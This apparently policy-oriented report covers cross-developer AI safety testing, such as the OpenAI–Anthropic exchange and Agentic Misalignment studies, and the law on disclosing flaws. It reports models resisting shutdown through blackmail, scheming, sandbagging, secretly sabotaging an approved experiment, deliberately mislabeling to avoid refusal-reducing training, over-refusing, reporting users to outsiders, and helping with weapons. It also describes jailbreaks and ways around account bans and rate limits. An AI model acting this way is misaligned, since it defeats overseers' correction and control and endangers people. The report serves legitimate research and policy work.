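The worst results OpenAI reported for Claude came from tests of factual knowledge without web access, in which the two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music and entertainment and answered only a quarter of the rest correctly. OpenAI's o3 refused far less often and gave more correct answers, but also invented more facts. On one of the tests, o3 and both Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

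Results like these let each company advertise whichever figure favors its own model. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The first model's maker can say its rival makes three times as many mistakes, and the second's can say its own model gives three times as many correct answers. OpenAI reported both the refusals and the errors, which gave readers a fairer picture than either claim would.

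OpenAI also corrected a result that would have favored its own models. It tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the apparent failures and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes explained most of the gap. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model declined politely or steered the user elsewhere, which the Claude models did more often.

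In another test, the models had to tutor students in math without giving them the answer. Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did much worse than Sonnet 4 without it. OpenAI's models can receive a "developer message", which has more authority than anything a user types. With such a message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left those scores out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent feature. This made the comparison more equal, but less representative of how a business would set up an OpenAI model.

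OpenAI's last group of tests measured scheming, which included lying, deliberately underperforming and cheating on a task. OpenAI designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly. Average rates stayed below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated this openly in its reasoning. Opus 4 seemed to avoid such language even when it behaved deceptively, which would make its behavior harder to monitor.

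OpenAI wrote nearly all of these scenarios to expose weaknesses in its own smaller reasoning models, so Claude may have looked better than it would have in scenarios aimed at Claude's weaknesses.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. An online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, lists help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. The models often complied with a direct request. But the tests also gave them a system prompt that encouraged them to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

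Anthropic also published results that favored its competitor, finding that o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures. Opus 4 was slightly more likely than the other models to report simulated corporate crimes to outsiders without permission. The Claude models were the most successful at secretly sabotaging tasks, although Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general skill at working independently.

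All the models sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator who was about to shut them down. In Anthropic's scenarios for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic designed these scenarios around Claude's known tendencies, so the low figures for OpenAI's models are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. In a separate set of extreme cases, o3 inappropriately refused about 4% of requests, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

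The results on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, show how hard it is to summarize a long report fairly. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that every tested model except o3 had some trouble with it, but IBTimes UK described a conversation in which o3 repeatedly accepted a simulated cancer patient's belief that a doctor was poisoning them. A model can do well on average and still produce an alarming transcript, which will usually get more attention than the average result.

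Anthropic used Claude-based agents to carry out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns each, and used Claude models to summarize and score much of the output. It acknowledged that using its own model to grade a competitor's is a source of bias. It also conceded that its testing software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practices and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because that model wasn't compatible with the API Anthropic's tools best supported.

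### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

On August 1, between the tests and the reports, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5's launch, in "direct violation" of Anthropic's terms (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The terms include the no-competition clause and a ban on reverse engineering.

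The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on programming, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and child sexual abuse material. After Anthropic blocked its access, OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard practice and helps improve safety. It called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic in return.

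Both companies may have described the same work accurately. If OpenAI's engineers asked Claude and an unreleased GPT-5 the same questions about self-harm, they were running a cross-model evaluation. If they then changed GPT-5 because Claude had answered better, Anthropic could argue that they had used Claude to build a competing product. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI used the results.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this to include OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic hadn't clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, later told TechCrunch that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

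Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that both companies said the withdrawal had nothing to do with their exchange. The timing partly supports them, since Anthropic went ahead with the joint publication less than four weeks later. Anthropic had also restricted access for competitive reasons in June, when it withdrew most of the programming company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity, and added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

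The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic punishes adverse findings. It does show that a developer can lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings, and its safety researchers may then be unable to test the next model. The developer could reduce this risk by giving its safety researchers a separate account that its product engineers can't use, and by recording what the researchers use it for.

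It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic repeated the exchange in 2026.

### Anthropic's studies of its competitors

Two months before the joint reports, Anthropic had published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managing email for a fictional company discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

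Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. It left the model few options besides accepting its replacement or blackmailing someone, and it put the compromising information where the model would see it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited the choices and said it knew of no such behavior in real use. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-4.1 would blackmail an actual employer. But the results are hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors, because Anthropic's own model tied for the worst score.

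*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog, covers newer models from six developers. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic and one for the UK AI Security Institute. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took one covert action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none.

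Twenty runs per model is a small sample. By the Wilson method, which the study uses for its error bars, 11 out of 20 runs is consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers also developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so they may have found the version that works best on Gemini. They warn against using the results to rank models.

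Google could also object that the study judged Gemini by the rules Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers pointed out that Google had published nothing comparable. Secretly sabotaging an employer's work would be bad behavior under almost any rules, so this objection matters more for borderline cases. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that the situation might be a test, which makes it harder to predict what Gemini would do in a real company.

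The same study contains very bad results for Claude. In one experiment, a model had to label whether another model had followed instructions. The prompt warned that an accurate label would be used to train future models not to refuse such requests. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%, compared with 11.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

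The sabotage results are easier to trust than those of the 2025 exchange because a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, classified the runs and the researchers put all 240 transcripts online. Google can therefore examine the 11 runs itself and dispute particular ones.

### Apple's paper on reasoning models

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models handled small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, even though their output limits allowed more.

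The best-known reply came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argued that models sometimes stopped on the Tower of Hanoi because writing out every move would exceed their output limit. The puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves with 10 disks and 32,767 with 15. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which six or more pairs of people must cross in a boat that holds three, had no solution under the rules. Apple counted failures on these puzzles against the models.

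Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about impossible puzzles was correct. That point doesn't explain the models' failures on smaller river crossings or their shorter reasoning. Apple's numbers showed a real weakness in models of early 2025, though the title claimed far more than the puzzles could establish. Many commentators also pointed out that Apple was well behind in AI and had reason to belittle the leaders' progress, but that motive doesn't affect whether a puzzle has a solution.

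### The dispute over a leaderboard

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, led a team, including university researchers, that published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025. The paper examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Developers advertise their positions in this ranking. The paper reported that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

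Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If all 27 versions are equally good and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer with more data can train its next model to suit the voters' tastes.

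LMArena, the organization behind the site, replied that it had invited every developer to submit models, so it wasn't unfair that some tested more versions than others. It also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models. The invitation resolves the complaint about favoritism if smaller developers knew about it and had the resources to use it, but the statistical complaint remains, because the best of 27 scores is inflated even if everyone may submit 27 versions. Earlier that month, LMArena had criticized Meta for promoting a high score from a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one the public could download.

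Cohere competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI, and its own models appeared in the ranking. The paper was less open to the charge of self-interest because it had university co-authors and focused on the leaderboard's rules rather than on the quality of any competitor's model. None of the companies named in these papers appears to have sued over them.

### Why capability scores are easier to publish

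Developers routinely publish competitors' scores when they announce a new model. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 in May 2025 listed Opus 4 at 72.5% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for OpenAI's o3 and 63.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hardly anyone would consider this comparison an attack, even though the lower scores reflect badly on OpenAI and Google.

Safety comparisons do appear in announcements, mostly when they favor the company making them. In November 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5 with a chart showing that it resisted prompt injection better than competing models from Google and OpenAI. This resistance is a capability of sorts, because customers want an assistant that strangers can't hijack. Announcing that a competitor's model helped plan a terrorist attack would be different, even if the finding came from an equally careful test.

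Developers have some good reasons to treat capability and safety results differently. SWE-bench Verified runs a program's own tests to check whether the model fixed a bug, and the competitor has often published a score for the same benchmark. A grader has to judge whether an answer about explosives is harmful. Criminals can also use a safety result to choose a model, and the customers most likely to read about it may not understand the test conditions.

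These differences justify more explanation and sometimes a delay, but not silence, since developers can leave out the dangerous answers. Developers also have less commercial reason to publish safety comparisons, because a higher programming score helps sell a model, while a paper about a competitor's dangerous answers may make customers nervous about AI in general.

Companies also risk criticism for publishing findings about themselves. When Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might report a user's crimes to the authorities in certain tests, much of the public anger was directed at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* reports that other people soon got similar behavior from OpenAI and xAI models. It quotes David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to the only car company that publicly counts the people its cars kill or injure. A developer that publishes its competitors' failures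 along with its own can correct the impression that only its own models behave this way, but it will also seem to be shifting the blame.

### What restrains rival developers

The clearest evidence that a developer suppressed a finding about a competitor comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind. The newspaper reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and imposed a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. An unnamed source told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because releasing it might look like hostile retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers about security flaws.

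If the source was right, DeepMind's managers worried less about a lawsuit than about how OpenAI would interpret the paper. Internal review would also explain why so few cases are known. Outsiders see only the papers that are published, and researchers whose managers reject a draft have usually promised to keep company business confidential.

The table separates what developers have done or said from what one can only infer about their reasons.

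| Restraint | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Losing access | Anthropic cut off OpenAI over its use of Claude | Labs withhold findings to avoid the same treatment |
| Retaliation | One unnamed source's account of the blocked ChatGPT paper | Other labs hold back for the same reason |
| Suspicion of self-interest | Commentators questioned Apple's motives | Labs expect this reaction and decide not to publish |
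| Internal approval | DeepMind reportedly tightened its review | Reviewers at other labs also stop papers about competitors |
| Courtesy | DeepMind researchers withheld a detail of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request | Labs tone down safety findings for the same reason |
| Antitrust caution | Anthropic asked US regulators in 2023 for guidance on safety cooperation | Lawyers advise against agreements about what to publish |

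Courtesy often improves a finding. By checking the grader's mistakes, OpenAI's researchers did Anthropic a favor and gave readers a more accurate result. Courtesy becomes a problem when researchers leave out a correct number because they expect to work with the other lab again or hope to get a job there.

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, so it is legally risky for AI developers to agree to keep quiet about each other's safety failures. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and the dentists had no convincing justification for acting together. Developers who agreed to keep quiet would also be withholding information that customers want.

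An agreement to test each other's models and publish everything gives customers more information and is much easier to defend, but its details could still cause trouble. For example, a joint rule to leave out any result that might hurt sales lacks the obvious safety purpose of a rule to delay publishing a working jailbreak until both companies have fixed it. Developer B and the rival lab would be safest agreeing only on access, timing and the handling of dangerous material, and leaving each other free to write whatever the results support.

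## How did security researchers gain room to publish flaws?

Rival AI developers have no agreed process for reporting bad results to each other. Security researchers, who look for flaws that attackers could exploit in computer systems, once had the same problem. In the early 2000s, a researcher who reported a flaw might hear nothing from the company or get a letter from its lawyers. Most large software companies now publish an address for such reports, and many pay for them.

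Security researchers gained room to publish flaws as vendors gradually accepted a routine for reporting and publishing them, and as US courts and agencies narrowed or clarified two laws that had made the work risky. Two well-known early disputes did not bring about this change, because they ended without a final ruling on what a researcher may publish.

### The music industry's public challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break six technologies it was considering for protecting recordings. Four were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the music that a player could check for before playing a file. For each watermark, contestants received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound.

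Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, took part with colleagues from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox. They compared the two versions of the first song to work out what a mark had changed. One mark was a pattern of very faint echoes. The team reported defeating all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed. The prize was up to $10,000, but winners had to keep their methods confidential, so the team gave up the money in order to publish.

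A workshop accepted the team's paper for presentation in April 2001. Earlier that month, Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the record companies' trade association, wrote to Felten that publishing could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. He also argued that publication went beyond what contestants had agreed to when they clicked to accept the rules. Felten withdrew the paper, and the industry then said it had never intended to sue.

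In June the team asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publication was lawful. It presented the paper at another conference in August, after the industry had dropped its objections. A single letter had delayed the paper by about four months, although the industry had invited the research. In November the judge dismissed the case because no real dispute remained, so the next researcher to get such a letter still had no ruling to rely on.

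### Boston's subway tickets

In 2008 three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, studied the Boston subway's payment system for a class. One type of ticket stored its balance on a magnetic stripe, and the students found they could rewrite it to more than $600. They announced a talk about the work with the question "Want free subway rides for life?" and planned to give it on August 10 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas.

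The students met the transit agency on August 4. They say they had always planned to leave out the details needed to repeat the attack. On August 8 the agency sued them and MIT under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The next day a judge temporarily barred the students from giving out information that would help anyone get around the fare system's security.

The order came too late to keep the flaw secret. Conference staff had already handed out the slides on a CD, and the agency had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filings. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, a second judge, George O'Toole, refused to extend the order. The agency had relied on a provision against transmitting information that damages a computer, and O'Toole thought this probably didn't cover a talk to an audience. The agency later dropped the suit, and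 in December the students agreed to help it improve the system.

The agency's complaint was reasonable, since nobody can repair a city's ticketing system in six days. It told the court it needed five months. The students could reasonably reply that an agency with a veto might keep finding reasons to ask for more time. Neither side could cite an accepted timetable.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

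Some groups had already proposed timetables. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. Similar rules became part of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the maker first and publishes after an agreed or fixed period. It usually has five steps:

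1. **Report.** The researcher privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw, often including a short program that triggers it.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report, repeats the test and says whether it agrees that the flaw is real.
3. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch. The researcher may check that the patch works.
4. **Deadline.** The researcher's waiting period runs out, whether or not the vendor has finished.
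5. **Publication.** The researcher publishes the technical details, and the vendor tells customers what to install. A shared reference number lets everyone see that they are discussing the same flaw.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has one of the best-known deadlines. Under its "90+30" rule, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90. The team allows only seven days for a fix if attackers are already using the flaw, and can give a vendor up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready.

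The team has changed the rule several times. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when the vendor had fixed the flaw sooner, unless both sides agreed otherwise (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). A year later it added the separate 30 days for users (The Record, 2021). In July 2025 it announced a trial in which it also tells the public about each report within roughly a week (Willis, 2025). These notices give the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about this change (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025).

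### Why the vendor can't have a veto

A vendor pays for the repair and suffers the embarrassment, while its customers bear most of the risk if the flaw stays open. If the vendor could veto publication, it could keep postponing an expensive repair while customers kept using a product they wrongly thought was safe. With a fixed deadline, the vendor must repair the flaw in time or have it published unrepaired.

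Vendors seem to respond to deadlines. When Google's Project Zero announced its 2020 policy, it said vendors were meeting its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. The figure doesn't show how many flaws they would have fixed anyway, and a student's report may not get as much attention as Google's.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw when the deadline expires can help attackers and look like an attack on a competitor. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A Microsoft manager complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha". Google added the 14-day extension the following month.

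Google could defend itself because it had set its 90-day deadline before anyone found that flaw, and because Project Zero also applies it to Google's own products. Without a fixed rule, readers would have had to guess whether Google had chosen the date to hurt Microsoft. The same protection would help an AI lab that publishes bad results about a competitor.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The 1986 law that Boston's transit agency used makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has, and lets companies sue over some violations. Prosecutors and some courts read it as covering people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a purpose the owner had forbidden. On that reading, anyone who broke a website's terms of service might be committing a crime.

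The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a license plate in a police database for about $5,000. His department let him use the database only for police work, but the Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the Act. Under the ruling, people exceed their access by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, not by using permitted ones for a bad reason.

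The university group is in a good position under this test because it has a valid account and Developer B's model answers its requests. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can bar access or whether a contract can too. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. So if Developer B closed the group's account and told it to stay away, opening another under a different name would be much riskier than sending the first 1,000 requests.

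In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Demanding money from a vendor in return for silence doesn't qualify as good-faith research.

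The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it. It is also unclear how much AI testing the policy covers. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting flaws, said that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Testing whether an outsider can make an AI assistant leak a customer's files is clearly security research. The public has just as much interest in whether a model gives women worse advice about loans, but testing for that probably isn't security research.

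### Copyright law and the request for an AI exemption

The law that worried Felten, section 1201 of the Copyright Act, has also become less threatening. In its 2024 rule, the U.S. Copyright Office describes the section as forbidding people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so someone who breaks a digital lock to look for flaws in a car's software could violate section 1201 without copying anything for sale.

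Every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. One has covered good-faith security research since the 2015 round. It applies to a device the researcher has lawfully acquired, or a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the work. The university group meets neither condition, because it has no copy of Developer B's model and no permission for a safety test.

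In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. HackerOne and a group of academics, including Longpre, supported him and asked that the exemption also cover research on other harmful outputs. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption in the office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024).

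Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. But the supporters had to show that section 1201 was what stood in the way, and she concluded that it almost certainly wasn't. She went through the three kinds of barrier that they had described:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | They open a new account after a ban, or borrow a colleague's | Most courts have held that entering valid login details isn't circumvention, even if the owner hasn't authorized their use |
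| Rate limits | They space out their requests, or switch internet addresses | A rate limit asks users to hold back and doesn't require anything from them to gain access |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | They write jailbreak prompts | An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system appears to process a jailbreak like any other prompt |

The supporters' best evidence came from two studies. In one, researchers testing jailbreaks left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because its maker, Baidu, kept suspending accounts. The other was Southen's work on Midjourney. Perlmutter agreed that account controls had affected both, but saw no sign that section 1201 had. Southen had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and nothing suggested that Midjourney had threatened him under that law.

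She also worried that an exemption for one kind of AI test could let companies argue that every other kind was illegal. A lawyer for the entertainment companies opposing the request had pointed out at a hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this analysis but still favored granting one. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as circumvention, because the developer has trained the model not to reveal it. Perlmutter disagreed, but courts don't have to follow her view. A tester who extracts system prompts therefore faces more legal risk than one who counts harmful answers, under section 1201 as well as trade secret law.

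The Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research. An official told reporters that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201" and that the denial was not a judgment on its merits (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which favored an exemption, called the result a partial win but noted that AI researchers still had no clear legal safe harbor and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remained illegal.

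Although the decision was a refusal, the university group can cite it as an official, detailed argument that sending 1,000 harmful requests through a paid account doesn't violate section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office described the actual obstacle as companies' control of their closed systems through their terms of service. No copyright exemption can remove it. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act, but said she would have had serious reservations about an exemption for testing on other people's servers, partly because the owner pays for the computing.

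### The next round of exemptions

Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to return in the next round with better evidence. That round is now under way, and its exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and announced on October 28, 2026 that it would recommend renewing all but one, which covers repairing medical devices. The security research exemption is on the official list of those up for renewal (U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026)), so it looks likely to be renewed.

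It is unclear whether anyone has tried again to win an AI exemption. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the office grouped 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Gayed names six of the ten, including captioning, smart televisions and video games, and none of the six concerns AI research. The first comments are due on December 7, 2026.

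State lawmakers haven't provided legal protection either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers without protecting security researchers who use AI models in their work.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and has no defense for research. Parliament passed it partly because a technology journalist had broken into BT's systems, according to Computer Weekly. British security companies have campaigned for years to change it.

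On December 3, 2025, the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defense for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they meet certain safeguards (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025)). Progress was slow at first. Members of the House of Lords proposed adding a defense to a crime bill, then withdrew the amendment (the CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*). In February 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Computer Misuse Act (Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026)). The next day an opposition spokesman, Ben Spencer, asked a committee to support a clause that would only have required ministers to review within a year whether a defense was needed (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)).

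In May 2026 the government included the reform in its planned National Security Bill. The Record reported that the campaigners called this a turning point but said its success would depend on whether the defense was clear and workable. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record later that month that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Even a broad defense would protect testers only from prosecution, and companies could still close their accounts.

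### How a model's failures differ from a software bug

A software flaw usually either exists or doesn't. The university group found a rate, 180 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and it is much harder to say when Developer B has fixed a rate. Suppose Developer B updates its model and the count falls to 150. The measured rate drops by 3 percentage points, but treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 6.3 points for the improvement, so the model may not have improved. Comparing the answers request by request could narrow that range.

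Developer B could also train its model to refuse those particular requests. To detect this, the group could send Developer B only 500 of the 1,000 requests and keep the rest secret. Before the update, the model might comply with 90 requests in each half. If it then complied with 5 from the first half and 80 from the second, Developer B would have fixed little beyond the requests it was sent.

Flaws in an AI model's safeguards may have no complete fix. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that safeguards work statistically and that people disagree about which answers are undesirable. It cited one test of 200 requests in which Nvidia's filtering software blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 2 to 5% of the helpful ones. A developer can usually reduce harmful answers further by accepting more wrongful refusals, a tradeoff that rarely arises in patching a ticket machine.

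The same failure can affect many companies at once. In 2023 researchers found strings of odd-looking text that, when added to a forbidden request, often got several developers' models to comply. They told the affected companies before publishing. The software industry has struggled with such cases too. Researchers told chip makers about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in mid-2017, and the companies agreed to keep them secret until January 9, 2018. The flaws became public six days early, after outsiders noticed programmers making unexplained changes to operating systems. When more companies are involved, the wait before publication tends to be longer and a leak more likely.

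The last difference matters most for cross-model evaluation. A report about a Windows flaw is useful even if it never mentions Apple, but in the sentence "Developer B's model complies three times as often", the comparison is the main finding. Each developer can correct mistakes about its own model, but neither can check the other's result in private. They would also want different publication dates, with the better-scoring company preferring to publish right away and Developer B preferring to release a new model first. If the group waits for Developer B's update and then retests only that model, the comparison is no longer fair to the other company.

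Security researchers also had more bargaining power, because they often didn't need the vendor's help to keep testing. If a vendor ignored them, they could publish everything immediately, which gave vendors a good reason to accept a routine that delayed publication. The university group has less leverage because it can only threaten to publish the results it already has.

### The parts that still work for AI

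Of the security researchers' practices, private reporting before publication transfers best to AI models. A developer that receives the requests, the answers and the scoring rule can spot an error, such as the image limit that ruined one of Stenstrom and colleagues' scores, before the findings become public. The group should finish its tests and save its records before sending the report, because Developer B might close the account in response. Notice also gives a developer time to ask a court to block publication, as Boston's transit agency did. That risk seems worth taking for most findings, because AI developers rarely sue and US judges are reluctant to block publication.

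A deadline that the developer can't veto also suits adverse findings about AI models, but 90 days is too long for most of them. Software researchers delay publication mainly to stop attackers from using a flaw before the patch is ready. An attacker can't use the number 180, so the group needs to wait only long enough for Developer B to check the work, although a working jailbreak would justify a longer wait. Waiting 90 days would often mean publishing after a newer model had come out, as happened to OpenAI and Anthropic in about seven weeks.

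Some AI companies have adopted parts of the routine. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", as CyberScoop reports. But the policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems solely to identify a reportable vulnerability. That definition might cover testing for a jailbreak, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover compiling a table that compares four companies' rates of harmful answers. Researchers who publish such a table would need other protection, such as the safe harbors that researchers have proposed for AI.

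To compare models, the group would have to give every developer the same notice and set one publication date before seeing any results. It could test all the models in the same week, label each score with the test date, and report later updates separately. Developer B could respond but couldn't change which models the paper compares.

Outsiders can't count dropped findings in either security research or AI testing, and Project Zero's newest step might help with this. If testers publicly recorded each report within a week of sending it, naming the developer and the planned publication date, outsiders could see when a paper never appeared. But readers would also hear that Developer B had a problem before anyone had checked the result, and the problem might turn out to be a faulty grader.

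## What would a safe harbor for AI evaluation protect, and who offers one?

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. An AI developer can promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and reporting (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend the tester's account for that work (a technical safe harbor). If Developer B offered both, the university group could send its 1,000 requests and report the 180 harmful answers with little fear of a lawsuit or a lost account. Researchers have drafted wording for these promises, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly makes both for ordinary tests of how its models behave.

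### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues wrote text that any AI company could add to its disclosure policy. The legal half makes four promises to researchers who follow the company's rules:

- The company won't claim that they illegally circumvented its technical protections under section 1201 of the Copyright Act.
- It will treat their research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
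- It waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.
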